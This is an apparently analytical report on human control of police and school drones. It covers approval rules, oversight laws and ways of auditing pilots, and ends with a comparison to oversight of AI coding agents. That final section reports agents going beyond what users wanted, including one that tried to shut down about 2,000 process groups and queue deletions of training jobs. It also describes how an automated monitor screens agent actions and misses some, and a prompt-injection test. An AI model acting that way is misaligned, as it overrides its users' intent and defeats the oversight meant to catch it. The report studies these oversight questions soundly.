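No pilot has yet used one of these drones against a real attacker. Marston says they overwhelmed three special forces soldiers who played the shooters in an early demonstration, and his company has applied for grants to pay for a more formal study. Florida plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. With only three schools, the state will almost certainly have no shooting to study, so its review may show that the drones are popular and fast but not whether they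 work. Friedman's objection to Axon's drone also applies to these, because they can't get through a closed door, although they can break some windows, and teachers close their doors in a lockdown.

Marston told the Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. Responding to a knife is reasonable, but it already extends the system's use beyond the shootings that persuaded legislators to pay for it.

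### Robots that search and patrol

Most police ground robots carry cameras but no weapons. New York's police tried Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, but gave it up in 2021 after public anger over its use in places such as a public housing building. The city bought two more in 2023. Spot balances, climbs stairs and steps around obstacles on its own, while an officer with a handheld controller decides where it goes and interprets its video.

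The Knightscope K5, a wheeled robot about as tall as a person, was more independent. New York tested one in the Times Square subway station from September 2023 until early 2024. It could drive itself around a mapped area and record video, and it had a button that connected passengers to a live person. It could not climb stairs or arrest anyone, and police officers had to accompany it on its overnight patrols, so it did not reduce the number of officers the city needed.

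SWAT teams, which handle armed standoffs, mainly use robots to look inside a building before anyone enters. In March 2024, a man barricaded in a house in Barnstable, Massachusetts, knocked over a state police robot dog and shot it three times. If the police had sent an officer in first, the man might have shot the officer, and the police might have shot him.

The same robots can also apply force. In Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024, officers used a robot to put tear gas into an armed man's motel room, then pinned him with the robot when he came out. An operator controlled it remotely throughout. The episode drew far less attention than San Francisco's policy, although it involved an actual use of force.

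### Why people have kept this decision

Automating force would save very little labor. Departments have automated flying and watching the sky because paying staff to do those jobs thousands of times a year is expensive. A SWAT team may never need to decide whether to kill someone with explosives, and if it does, a commander will already be at the scene. Departments have had little reason to give up human control over force, so the fact that they have kept it is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems.

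A decision to use force is also much more visible than a drone launch. A needless flight over a backyard may appear as one line in a log, while the Dallas bomb case made international news and went to a grand jury. If software had chosen to detonate the bomb, prosecutors and the public would have asked who approved the software, a question any police chief would want to avoid.

Liability is another reason for caution, because schools and companies don't yet know who would pay if a drone injured the wrong student. Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, asks whether a school would have the kind of legal immunity that often protects police officers. If a pilot was in control, the company can argue that one employee made a mistake. If its software picked the target, every drone it had sold might have the same fault. But the threat of lawsuits could also lead more schools to install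 drones. Yona raises the possibility that a student shot at a school without them might sue the district for failing to install them.

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or support customers who did. The pledge is useful because these robots can climb stairs and move easily through a house. But it doesn't cover companies that never signed it, and police can arm older robots themselves, as Dallas police did when they attached explosive to a bomb-disposal robot.

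Public votes have worked as a check when people noticed them. San Francisco's supervisors reversed their vote within a week because the policy stated plainly that robots could kill. State legislatures, however, mostly approved the school drones as part of their budgets. A Georgia legislator who supports the drones told the Inquirer that hundreds of his colleagues agreed with him, because they had voted for the budget that funded them. A mother near Atlanta learned from television that the state had approached her child's school about hosting the drones.

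### What could weaken it

Speed is the most likely reason for software to take over the decision. Brown had hours to hear a plan and consider it. San Francisco's policy reserved the order for senior officers, which would also have taken time. A company that promises to reach an attacker in 15 seconds leaves no time to brief a police chief, so it has to give the decision to whoever is already watching the screen. If a competitor promised to spray the attacker in five seconds, a person might not have time to decide at all.

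Marston and Smith have both compared their drones to fire sprinklers. A sprinkler works without anyone's approval because heat breaks a seal and releases the water. Releasing water in a burning room without approval is acceptable, but an armed drone has to choose between people.

There is also a temptation to let software steer the drone. A drone flying at 60 miles an hour covers 88 feet in a second. If the video and the pilot's commands together take a tenth of a second to travel between Florida and Texas, the drone is nearly nine feet from its position on the pilot's screen when a command takes effect. Software on the drone could aim more accurately, and police drones can already follow a person the pilot has selected. In Ukraine, where Marston got his idea, some attack drones steer themselves for the last part of the flight because jamming can cut the pilot's connection.

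Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Campus Guardian Angel's drones aim and attack automatically once the pilot has chosen a person. If they did, the pilot would still have given the order, and better aim might spare a bystander. But a pilot who is steering can turn away if the person raises empty hands. With automatic aiming, the pilot would have to notice the hands and cancel the attack, perhaps with less than a second left.

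The law offers limited protection because it often restricts only lethal weapons. In 2015 a North Dakota legislator proposed banning all weapons on police drones. After being lobbied on behalf of the police, the legislature banned only lethal ones, so the law does not prohibit drones with Tasers or pepper spray. San Francisco's 2022 ban likewise covers only deadly force. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA allows it, but the FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings.

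Such laws cover the worst outcome but not the uses of force that are easiest to expand. A police chief who orders the use of a bomb expects an investigation, while a pilot who sprays the wrong teenager with pepper gel may only have to fill in a form. A department or company that uses pepper gel often enough will have the same reason to automate spraying that police had to automate flying.

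## What laws and policies require of the human, and how to test it

When Berkeley, California, could only borrow police drones from other agencies, the watch commander, the police chief and the city manager all had to approve each use. Maftah counted this chain of approval among the policy's strengths. In March 2026 the city proposed buying its own drones, under draft rules that dropped this requirement. In *Public Safety Technology*, the city manager and the police chief, Buddenhagen and Louis (2026), listed 13 purposes for which "authorized operators may deploy" a drone without anyone else's approval.

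Rules about human control usually require that a person be present, approve the action, be able to stop the system, or give a reason. A person can meet any of these requirements without ever considering whether a drone should fly. A department can find out whether its people are deciding anything only by measuring it, and few rules require that.

### Who may send a drone

Many police departments buy their manuals from Lexipol, a company that sells model policies, so drone rules in different cities often share whole paragraphs. The rules can differ only in a few words about who approves a flight.

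Chula Vista Police Department's *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Operations* (2020) requires flights to be authorized by the chief "or the authorized designee, depending on the type of mission." The city's police chief told the Police Executive Research Forum (2023), a policing research group, that the teleoperator chooses which emergency calls get a drone, so the teleoperator is probably the designee for those calls. If so, the person who wants the flight also approves it. The policy reserves drones for cases in which other means are unavailable or less effective, but it doesn't require the teleoperator to record which other means they considered.

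In Washington State, the *Pullman PD drone policy* requires the chief or the operations commander to approve a flight, or the on-duty supervisor if neither can be reached. The person who runs the drone program cannot authorize one. That gives the decision to someone with less interest in promoting the program, but reaching a commander would take longer than many dock-launched drones take to arrive.

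Two California cities have different rules for approving drone flights. Pinole Police Department's *Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Operations* (2025) requires the record of each flight to include its purpose and the supervisor who approved it. Santa Monica Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operations* (2023) calls for a standard procedure for evaluating flight requests, but exempts first-responder drones and those that officers carry in the field, whose flights are the most likely to become routine.

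A rule can also require a person to act without giving them a choice. The San Francisco Department of Emergency Management's *Department of Emergency Management Gunshot Detection Hardware and Services Surveillance Technology Policy* (2024) has a dispatch supervisor view each ShotSpotter alert and enter it in the dispatch system as an incident. The policy gives no grounds for leaving an alert out, so the job as written is data entry, though an experienced supervisor might still question an alert.

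Berkeley's draft gives the operator very wide discretion. Its third purpose, responding to calls for service "to verify the nature of the incident," could cover almost any call. Police chief Jennifer Louis defended the draft by saying drones would be deployed "only for specific calls," according to KTVU's *Berkeley delays vote on $2M Flock surveillance expansion*.

The city's civilian oversight body, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, wanted tighter limits. Its *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) called for a supervisor to approve each flight beforehand, except during urgent threats to public safety, and for a trial limited to a few types of call. Council member O'Keefe proposed her own list of permitted conditions in *Supplemental Agenda Material for Supplemental Packet 2* (2026). Her amendment failed by five votes to four on May 7, after 156 people had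 spoken, according to the minutes (Berkeley City Council, 2026).

The council adopted an amended drone policy that night. The draft had allowed flights in response to "active criminal activity" at mass gatherings. The amended version requires probable cause of a felony and an active threat of serious bodily injury. An operator must now establish both before sending a drone to a festival, and an auditor can later check whether both were met.

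### What elected officials decide

California's AB 481, passed in 2021, requires a city council to approve police drones and the policy for using them, but leaves individual flights to the police. The council must first find that the drones are necessary because no other reasonable option would protect officers and civilians as well. It must also review its approval every year, using a report from the police.

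Berkeley's police argued that the alternative was to hire many more officers, which they could not do. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board thought this argument relied too much on description. It asked how often officers had needed an aerial view, how long they had waited for borrowed drones, and how often they were injured on the relevant kinds of calls. A council can make the required finding without those numbers, so the quality of the test depends on how hard its members press for evidence.

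Berkeley police counted 23 public meetings on their surveillance technology over more than three years, and the city council still declined to sign the full contract. AB 481 and the city's own surveillance law forced elected officials to deliberate over the purchase, but neither law requires anyone to deliberate over a drone launch.

New York City requires less of its elected officials, since the City Council does not have to approve a surveillance tool before police use it. The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police to publish a policy for their surveillance tools and accept public comments, and the city's inspector general checks compliance. Amendments in 2025 require a separate policy for each technology, instead of one general document for several, and more detail about which outside bodies receive the data. Public comments have led the department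 to delete its statement that ShotSpotter used no AI.

### Federal and European rules

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, defines AI as *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Federal agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and train their operators. They must also provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm.

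The memorandum does not bind city police. Even a federal agency with drones could argue about the words "principal basis." If a pilot clicks to approve each launch the software prompts, the agency might argue that the pilot's judgment was the basis for the launch. The system could then fall outside the rules meant for it, even if the pilot never refuses a prompt.

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about emergency calls. Its list of high-risk uses includes evaluating and classifying emergency calls, and dispatching or prioritizing police, firefighters and medical crews. Software that listens to a call and recommends a drone would probably qualify. If a product only transcribed the call, its vendor could try to claim the Act's exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks.

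Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remember that they may be relying on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
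- stop it safely with a button or similar control

A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning it to a pilot who is handling four urgent scenes and has no time to read the prompts would be poor evidence of compliance.

None of this requires a person to approve each dispatch. A drone that took off automatically could comply if a trained pilot understood the system and could recall the flight. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police.

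The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch. European emergency services can therefore buy and install these systems for another year before Article 14 applies.

### How to comply without deciding

| What a rule demands | Example | How to meet it without deciding anything |
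|---|---|---|
| A person present | San Francisco's gunshot policy | Copy every alert into the dispatch system |
| A person approving | Chula Vista's and Pullman's drone policies | Approve every request |
| A person able to stop the system | Article 14 | Have a working stop button and never look at the screen |
| A person giving a reason | Pinole's flight record | Enter the same purpose every time |

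Requiring a person to be present is the weakest of these demands. An approval means more if the approver can refuse without serious consequences, as Pullman's commander probably can. The ability to stop a flight can be valuable even if it goes unused for months, but only if someone is watching. A written reason is useful because another person can compare it with the 911 call and the video.

### What would make control meaningful

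Campaigners and diplomats debating autonomous weapons popularized the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s, mostly without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means the system responds to relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so its behavior should change if a good reason not to act appears. *Tracing* means the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognizes that others may hold them responsible for it. That person may be an operator, designer or commander.

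Suppose a woman calls 911 because her brother is standing on a footbridge with a knife. Software detects the word "knife" and prompts a drone launch. She then adds that he is terrified of being watched and that their uncle has almost talked him down.

The test for the tracking condition is whether the caller's second sentence can change what the drone does. It can if a pilot is still following the call and can hold the drone two blocks away, but not if the software launches on the word "knife" and nobody is listening any longer. Approval before take-off matters less here than whether someone who has the new information can still act on it.

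Tracing requires finding a person who knew that a single word had triggered the prompt, knew how close the drone would fly, and understood that the decision was theirs. A pilot who believed that a dispatcher had already assessed the call doesn't qualify. The chief who turned on the setting might qualify if they knew how often it would send drones to people in a mental health crisis.

A launch can meet one condition and fail the other. A chief may fully understand a crude keyword trigger and accept responsibility for it, but the trigger still won't account for the uncle. More capable software might account for him in a way that nobody in the department understands.

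Such software already exists for search and rescue. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes drones that use a language model to judge whether an object is a clue to a missing person. A drone can ignore the object, change its own search, ask other drones for help or leave the decision to a human operator. Another stage checks for legal and safety problems and can request human approval, for example for a flight into prohibited airspace.

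This responds to far more reasons than a keyword does, but the software also decides when to ask a person. If it overlooks a problem, it doesn't ask the operator. It can also be inconsistent. In one of the paper's examples, searchers are looking for a cyclist with a red bike and a drone finds a blue one. The model was asked twice whether the blue bike was relevant, and it answered yes once and no once.

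The two conditions do not always require a person to approve each flight. A fire chief might decide that a drone should investigate any smoke in an uninhabited canyon. If the chief understands the detector and the drone does what the chief intended, an automatic launch could satisfy both conditions better than one approved by an inattentive pilot.

The theory is less helpful when people's reasons conflict. The officers approaching the footbridge want a close view, while the sister wants the drone kept away. Both reasons are relevant, and the department still has to decide in advance which should prevail. A department could also meet the tracing requirement on paper by naming the pilot as the responsible person but giving that pilot no time to think, which is the risk Elish described.

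### Measuring the decision

Green argued that agencies should have to show that their human oversight works. For drone launches, the most obvious measure is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that pilots decline. It is useful only alongside others. Imagine three departments that each receive 1,000 prompts and refuse 20 of them:

| | Prompts that didn't merit a flight | Of these, refused | Needless flights |
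|---|---|---|---|
| Good alerts, careful pilots | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Poor alerts, careless pilots | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Poor alerts, pilots refusing at random | 200 | 4 | 196 |

All three have a refusal rate of 2%, but the pilots in the first caught every bad prompt, while the pilots' approval in the third was worthless. A low rate may mean that the alerts are good or that nobody reads them. To tell which, someone has to find out how many prompts deserved a flight.

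A supervisor could do this by reviewing a random sample of prompts without seeing what the pilot decided. The sample should include refusals, and the supervisor should then check what officers found at those scenes. If pilots declined 20 calls and three turned out to be stabbings, they were probably refusing too readily. If none of the 20 needed a drone, the refusals were sound, but the supervisor would still need to check the approved flights.

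Decision times are also a useful test. A 60-word summary of a call takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so a pilot who always clicks within three seconds isn't reading it. A slow click is harder to interpret because the pilot may have been looking at another drone, so the software should time the decision from when the pilot opens the prompt. A pilot who is thinking will usually take longer over an ambiguous call than an obvious one, and if the times are the same, the approval has probably become a habit.

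Departments can also plant test cases, like the fake weapons that airport screeners see. The software might prompt a drone pilot to launch for a man with a gun and attach a transcript in which the caller says the man is holding a garden hose. If the pilot approves, the software records the mistake and keeps the drone in its dock. Some tests should describe real emergencies, because otherwise a pilot who refused every prompt would get a perfect score. Others should leave out the prompt to check whether the pilot notices an urgent call that the software missed.

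A small number of tests proves little. If a pilot catches all of 30 planted errors, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%, with 95% confidence. At three tests a month, running those 30 would take ten months. Departments would also be reluctant to run tests during busy hours, when pilots are most likely to miss something, because a fake call could delay a real one.

A department should report its results separately for its busiest periods, along with the largest number of drones each pilot had in the air at once and the number of separate scenes they were watching. A pilot who averages one drone may have four on a Friday night. Suppose pilots spend 20 seconds on each prompt and refuse 4% of them on quiet mornings, but spend three seconds and refuse none when they have four drones up. The averages might look acceptable even though the pilots stop exercising control whenever the city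 is busy.

The stop command needs its own test, and checking that the button works covers only the drone's response. To test the pilot as well, an instructor can introduce an unannounced reason to call the drone back during a training flight, then time how long the pilot takes to notice it and how long the drone takes to turn around.

### Flight logs and the Chula Vista videos

Many of the safeguards cities adopt are records that others can check later. In its draft, Berkeley promises to publish the flight log and type of incident for each first-responder flight, typically within an hour of landing. Reporters have used public logs to discover flights over San Francisco festivals and to show that few Chula Vista flights had a recorded arrest. But a log includes only flights that happened, and the department writes the descriptions.

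Video would let outsiders check those descriptions. In 2021 Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked Chula Vista for all its police drone video from March of that year. The city refused, arguing that the recordings were investigative records, which California's public-records law exempts, and a trial court agreed.

In December 2023 a state appeals court ruled in *Castañares v. Superior Court* that the exemption did not automatically cover every video. The city could withhold video from an investigation file and video of police finding out whether someone had broken the law. The exemption did not cover video of other inquiries, such as a flight to look for a mountain lion or help a stranded driver. The court sent the case back for the trial court to sort the recordings into these three groups and consider whether releasing them would place too great a burden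 on the city.

The ruling prevents a department from treating all drone video as secret, but it gives the public the least access to the most informative video. Footage showing whether a reported "suspicious person" had done anything suspicious would probably fall into one of the two exempt groups. Checking those flights requires an auditor who is allowed to watch all the video.

Such an auditor also needs the video to exist. Berkeley's draft called for an audit of drone use every two years and for deleting video with no value as evidence within 60 days. An auditor reviewing a two-year period at its end would find ordinary flight video from only the last 8% of that period. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board asked for monthly audits, which would solve this problem, but it also wanted the department to delete most video sooner so that immigration authorities could not obtain it. The department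 could meet both aims by having an auditor watch a random sample each month before deletion.

A monthly sample of 50 flights would amount to about 12 hours of video at San Francisco's median flight length of 14 minutes. If one flight in ten were unjustified, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If one in 50 were unjustified, the auditor would see none in about a third of months and so would need several months of results.

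### When nobody reads the record

A log can expose a problem when someone reviews it. In July 2025, Berkeley police audited searches of their own Flock Safety license plate reader data and found that outside agencies had entered "ICE" and "CBP," the initials of two federal immigration agencies, as search terms.

In Mountain View, California, a statewide search feature was active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras for more than a year. According to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board, over 250 agencies made about 600,000 unauthorized searches, which went unnoticed because nobody was reviewing the access logs. The police chief turned off the cameras in February 2026, and the city council voted unanimously to end the contract.

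Flock has since decided to require its police customers, by January 1, to link each plate search to a criminal case and use software that flags unusual searches, according to *Powerful Public Safety Technology Needs Powerful Guardrails* (McNabb, 2026). The software can lock out a user while someone reviews the activity. These rules cover plate searches, not drone launches, but similar software could flag a pilot who repeatedly flew over the same house. Requiring a case number before launch would work less well, since a drone often leaves before anyone knows whether there is a case.

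Recorded reasons probably help most when the person giving them expects to be questioned about them, as the accountability experiment by Skitka and colleagues suggests. If a menu lists 13 permitted purposes and one of them fits nearly every call, pilots can easily choose that one each time. After landing, a pilot could write one sentence on why the drone was useful on that call. This would take perhaps 20 seconds, and the sentence would be much harder to reuse than a menu choice.

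### Limits, expiry dates and contracts

Neither Berkeley's draft nor Chula Vista's 2020 policy limits how many drones one pilot may fly, so FAA waivers set the number. A local cap would be easy to enforce in software. The evidence for a cap comes mainly from simulations, and no department seems to have compared pilots' decisions under different caps. Limiting how many separate active scenes a pilot handles would fit that evidence better than limiting aircraft, because a second drone that takes over from the first adds little work.

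When approval has an expiry date, the police have to return to the council with results to keep the program going, whereas under open-ended approval critics have to persuade the council to act. Maftah recommended a 12-month trial that would end automatically, with the council adopting measures of success by ordinance before the first flight. Setting the measures beforehand prevents a department from choosing those that turned out well.

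Berkeley used an expiry date for its plate readers. The council extended their contract by 12 months and asked for an assessment of their effectiveness at least 30 days before the extension ends. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026) reports that the council also sent the drones and other new equipment to competitive bidding. Flock had offered a 10% discount on new products, worth over $100,000, if the city signed by the end of March, but the council let that deadline pass.

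Stockton, also in California, committed itself for much longer. Its council voted 7–0 to add Flock drones for $3.15 million under a contract that runs to April 2031, according to Stocktonia's *Stockton approves $3.15M police drone program despite public opposition* (2026). The council can still hold annual reviews during those five years, but it has already agreed to pay for the program.

Contract terms can also determine who controls the software's settings. The agreement Flock offered Berkeley let the company make any upgrade it considered necessary without the city's consent, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board. The board blamed that kind of clause for the search features that appeared in Mountain View. Buddenhagen and Louis attributed problems in other cities to permissive default settings, and wrote that Flock had since made its defaults restrictive. Under either explanation,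 police had search features switched on that they had not knowingly chosen. An update could similarly reduce human control by making a suggested launch automatic, so a city should require its written consent for any change in who or what can start a flight.

The board also objected that Berkeley could leave the contract early only if Flock became insolvent or committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days. The contract capped Flock's liability at a year's fees, which the board estimated at $65,000 to $80,000 per program. The police pointed out that Flock had accepted all of the city attorney's changes and agreed to financial penalties for data breaches. In May the council asked staff to explore a penalty of $290,000 per violation in the plate-reader contract. Penalties that large could influence a vendor's choices, but only if the city has the records to prove a violation.

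### What departments object to

Police have reasonable objections to additional checks, and the most serious is delay. A drone that waits two minutes for a commander's approval may arrive after the officers and lose much of its value. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board allowed for this by exempting urgent threats from supervisor approval, though a pilot under time pressure might classify most calls as urgent.

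A department can also ask for approval while the drone is on its way. Berkeley's draft requires the cameras on first-responder drones to point at the horizon until the drones reach the scene. The software could keep the camera pointed at the horizon until a second person had reviewed the call and approved the flight. This would cause no delay if that person answered before the drone arrived. It would limit what the drone filmed on a needless flight, but would not prevent the drone from taking off.

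Cost is a weaker objection. If a supervisor spent one minute on each of the 10,000 missions Las Vegas flew in 2025, that would take about 167 hours a year, less than a tenth of a full-time job. Berkeley expected its docked drones and radar to cost about $277,000 a year after the first year. That figure leaves out pilots' pay because the department assumed their existing salaries would cover the work. Maftah reports that Chula Vista tried the same approach and ended up approving $1.5 million a year. A department that budgets nothing for pilots' work will regard any check that adds to it as an extra expense.

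The officer-safety argument is that a drone lets officers assess a threat from a distance, without having to make a split-second decision face to face. Berkeley's police also cited nearby agencies that had received almost no complaints about drones, including Hayward's department, which had received none in 75 deployments. This is weak evidence, because people rarely know that a drone has filmed them. The safety argument is plausible for armed suspects and building searches, but much less so for a noise complaint. Requiring approval only for minor calls would not slow the response to dangerous ones.

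## What the record suggests for overseeing AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, step by step, until it finishes a task or gets stuck. A developer might tell one to diagnose and fix a broken checkout page, then leave it to work for half an hour. The person in charge can approve each action beforehand, watch and interrupt, or review the finished work. In a drone program, the equivalents are approving a launch, recalling a drone in flight and auditing the flight log.

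Companies that sell AI agents have recorded how people respond to approval requests, but no police department seems to have published anything similar for drone launches. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has a commercial interest in showing that the agent needs fewer interruptions.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns of "approval fatigue." Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that the figure had risen to 97%. Yet users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task.

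As with drone launches, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the commands, since most are harmless. A developer who rejects a plan may just want a different design. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about the overall plan than about each command.

An experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

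The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and a developer with a real customer database might check more carefully. But the stakes were just as low early in a session, so the later decline is more convincing than the overall rate. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers added almost nothing to the automated check, catching six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The experiment did not test showing a person only the few requests that the software flags as doubtful, which might hold their attention better.

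Departments could run this kind of planted test on drone pilots. It provides stronger evidence of habitual approval than anything from a drone program. Pilots may be less prone to the habit because they approve fewer actions. Several pilots in Las Vegas shared about 27 missions a day in 2025, while Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, concluded from the earlier 93% figure that approving each action was not a meaningful safety control. That is an outside opinion, but it is based on the company's own data.

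### What replaces the click

The automated check, called auto mode, lets the agent read files and edit those in its own project without review. A second AI model examines riskier actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders those blocks.

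In company tests, the two passes together wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

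The company warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The experiment suggests that few people review carefully, at least after the fiftieth request, but someone who does would lose a safeguard by switching to auto mode.

### From approving to interrupting

Developers give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

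Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving the agent's steps to watching it and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead emphasized that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

The Decoder's caution is reasonable. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions, a 9% interruption rate would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than before. Users' most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons is clearly about preventing harm.

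People are also less involved in harder tasks. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic classified the actions with its own model and found that the model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but an agent won't ask about a problem it has overlooked, and neither will the search drones that decide when to consult their operator.

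### One engineer and several agents

In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes running three or four sessions in parallel and checking on them when needed. When the agent reviews a colleague's code, he goes back to checking each item himself. Russie, the lead drone pilot in Las Vegas, likewise gives more attention to a house he is guarding than to a returning drone.

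Fan-out, the number of drones or agents one person can handle, should be higher for an engineer than for a pilot, because an agent waiting for an answer only loses time, while a suspect can run when the pilot is looking at another screen. The danger comes from agents that act without waiting. In one long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, but an engineer checking another session might have found out too late to stop them.

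The evidence for this parallel is weak. It comes mainly from simulations and a few pilots' accounts for drones, and from a vendor's profile of a satisfied customer for agents. Neither of Anthropic's studies reports whether people catch fewer errors as they run more agents.

### How an exception became the default

The FAA issued its first observer-free waivers for emergencies in 2020 and introduced a standard version in 2025. Auto mode in Claude Code went through a similar change in under five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a preview for one type of subscription and records its release to all users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In October the company announced that it would extend this to most of its other Claude apps.

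Many users had already stopped approving each action. By June 2026, half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Auto mode is stricter than those broad rules because it sets them aside, but it removes a human check for people who had been reading every request. People who had chosen a different default kept it and were invited to switch at most once, so some of the least supervised sessions may not have changed.

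The timelines leave little doubt that exceptions became defaults in both fields, but they don't show that this was a mistake. Anthropic published test results with its decision, whereas the FAA had no central record of earlier flights when it standardized the police waiver. But Anthropic was deciding about its own product, mostly using its own measurements, while the FAA does not sell drones. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

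### What the laboratories say about their own staff

AI companies also use agents to develop their next models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of this research and says parts of it are becoming automated "but humans remain involved." Decrypt reported in October 2026 that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute.

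That figure doesn't show how much the person did. Someone who designs a change and corrects the agent five times is steering it, and someone who types one sentence and accepts the result may be too. It would be more useful to know which decisions the person made and how often those decisions changed the outcome. The same is true when a police department promises "human-piloted" flights.

In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads work on the Gemini models, said on the company's podcast that agents control part of its computing budget and use it to run experiments for the next model. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed the size of that share. Two days later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that he called AI's help in building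 its successors a major factor in the lab's progress. People can remain involved in most code changes while agents choose more of the experiments, so the 88% doesn't measure control over the research as a whole.

OpenAI emphasizes its ability to stop a model. In July, an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards the company has strengthened since the incident, including monitoring. Nine days earlier, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system to "track and stop AI workloads."

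The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a research job's model output stops within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet.

The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. As with recalling a drone, the full delay includes the time a person needs to notice the problem and decide to act, which could be hours if nobody is looking. The automatic stop removes the wait for a person, but only for one kind of problem the company defined in advance. For any other problem, how well people monitor the system matters more than how fast they can halt it.

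International scientists have called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A researcher who clicks "approve" on each of an agent's experiments could satisfy the wording of the rule while knowing little about what the agent is trying to build.

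### Good records and the next step

As part of its case for auto mode, Anthropic cited a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tried 72 attacks ten times each, all of which hid hostile instructions in material an agent would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode.

None of the 72 attacks succeeded in ten tries each with the check on. By the rule of three, this puts the success rate below about 1 in 24, with 95% confidence. The limit would be about 1 in 240 if all 720 tries were independent, but repeated tries at the same attack are not. The models also resisted almost every attack without the check, with an average success rate of 0.09%. The test is therefore encouraging about the models' resistance to attack, but it is weak evidence that auto mode adds protection.

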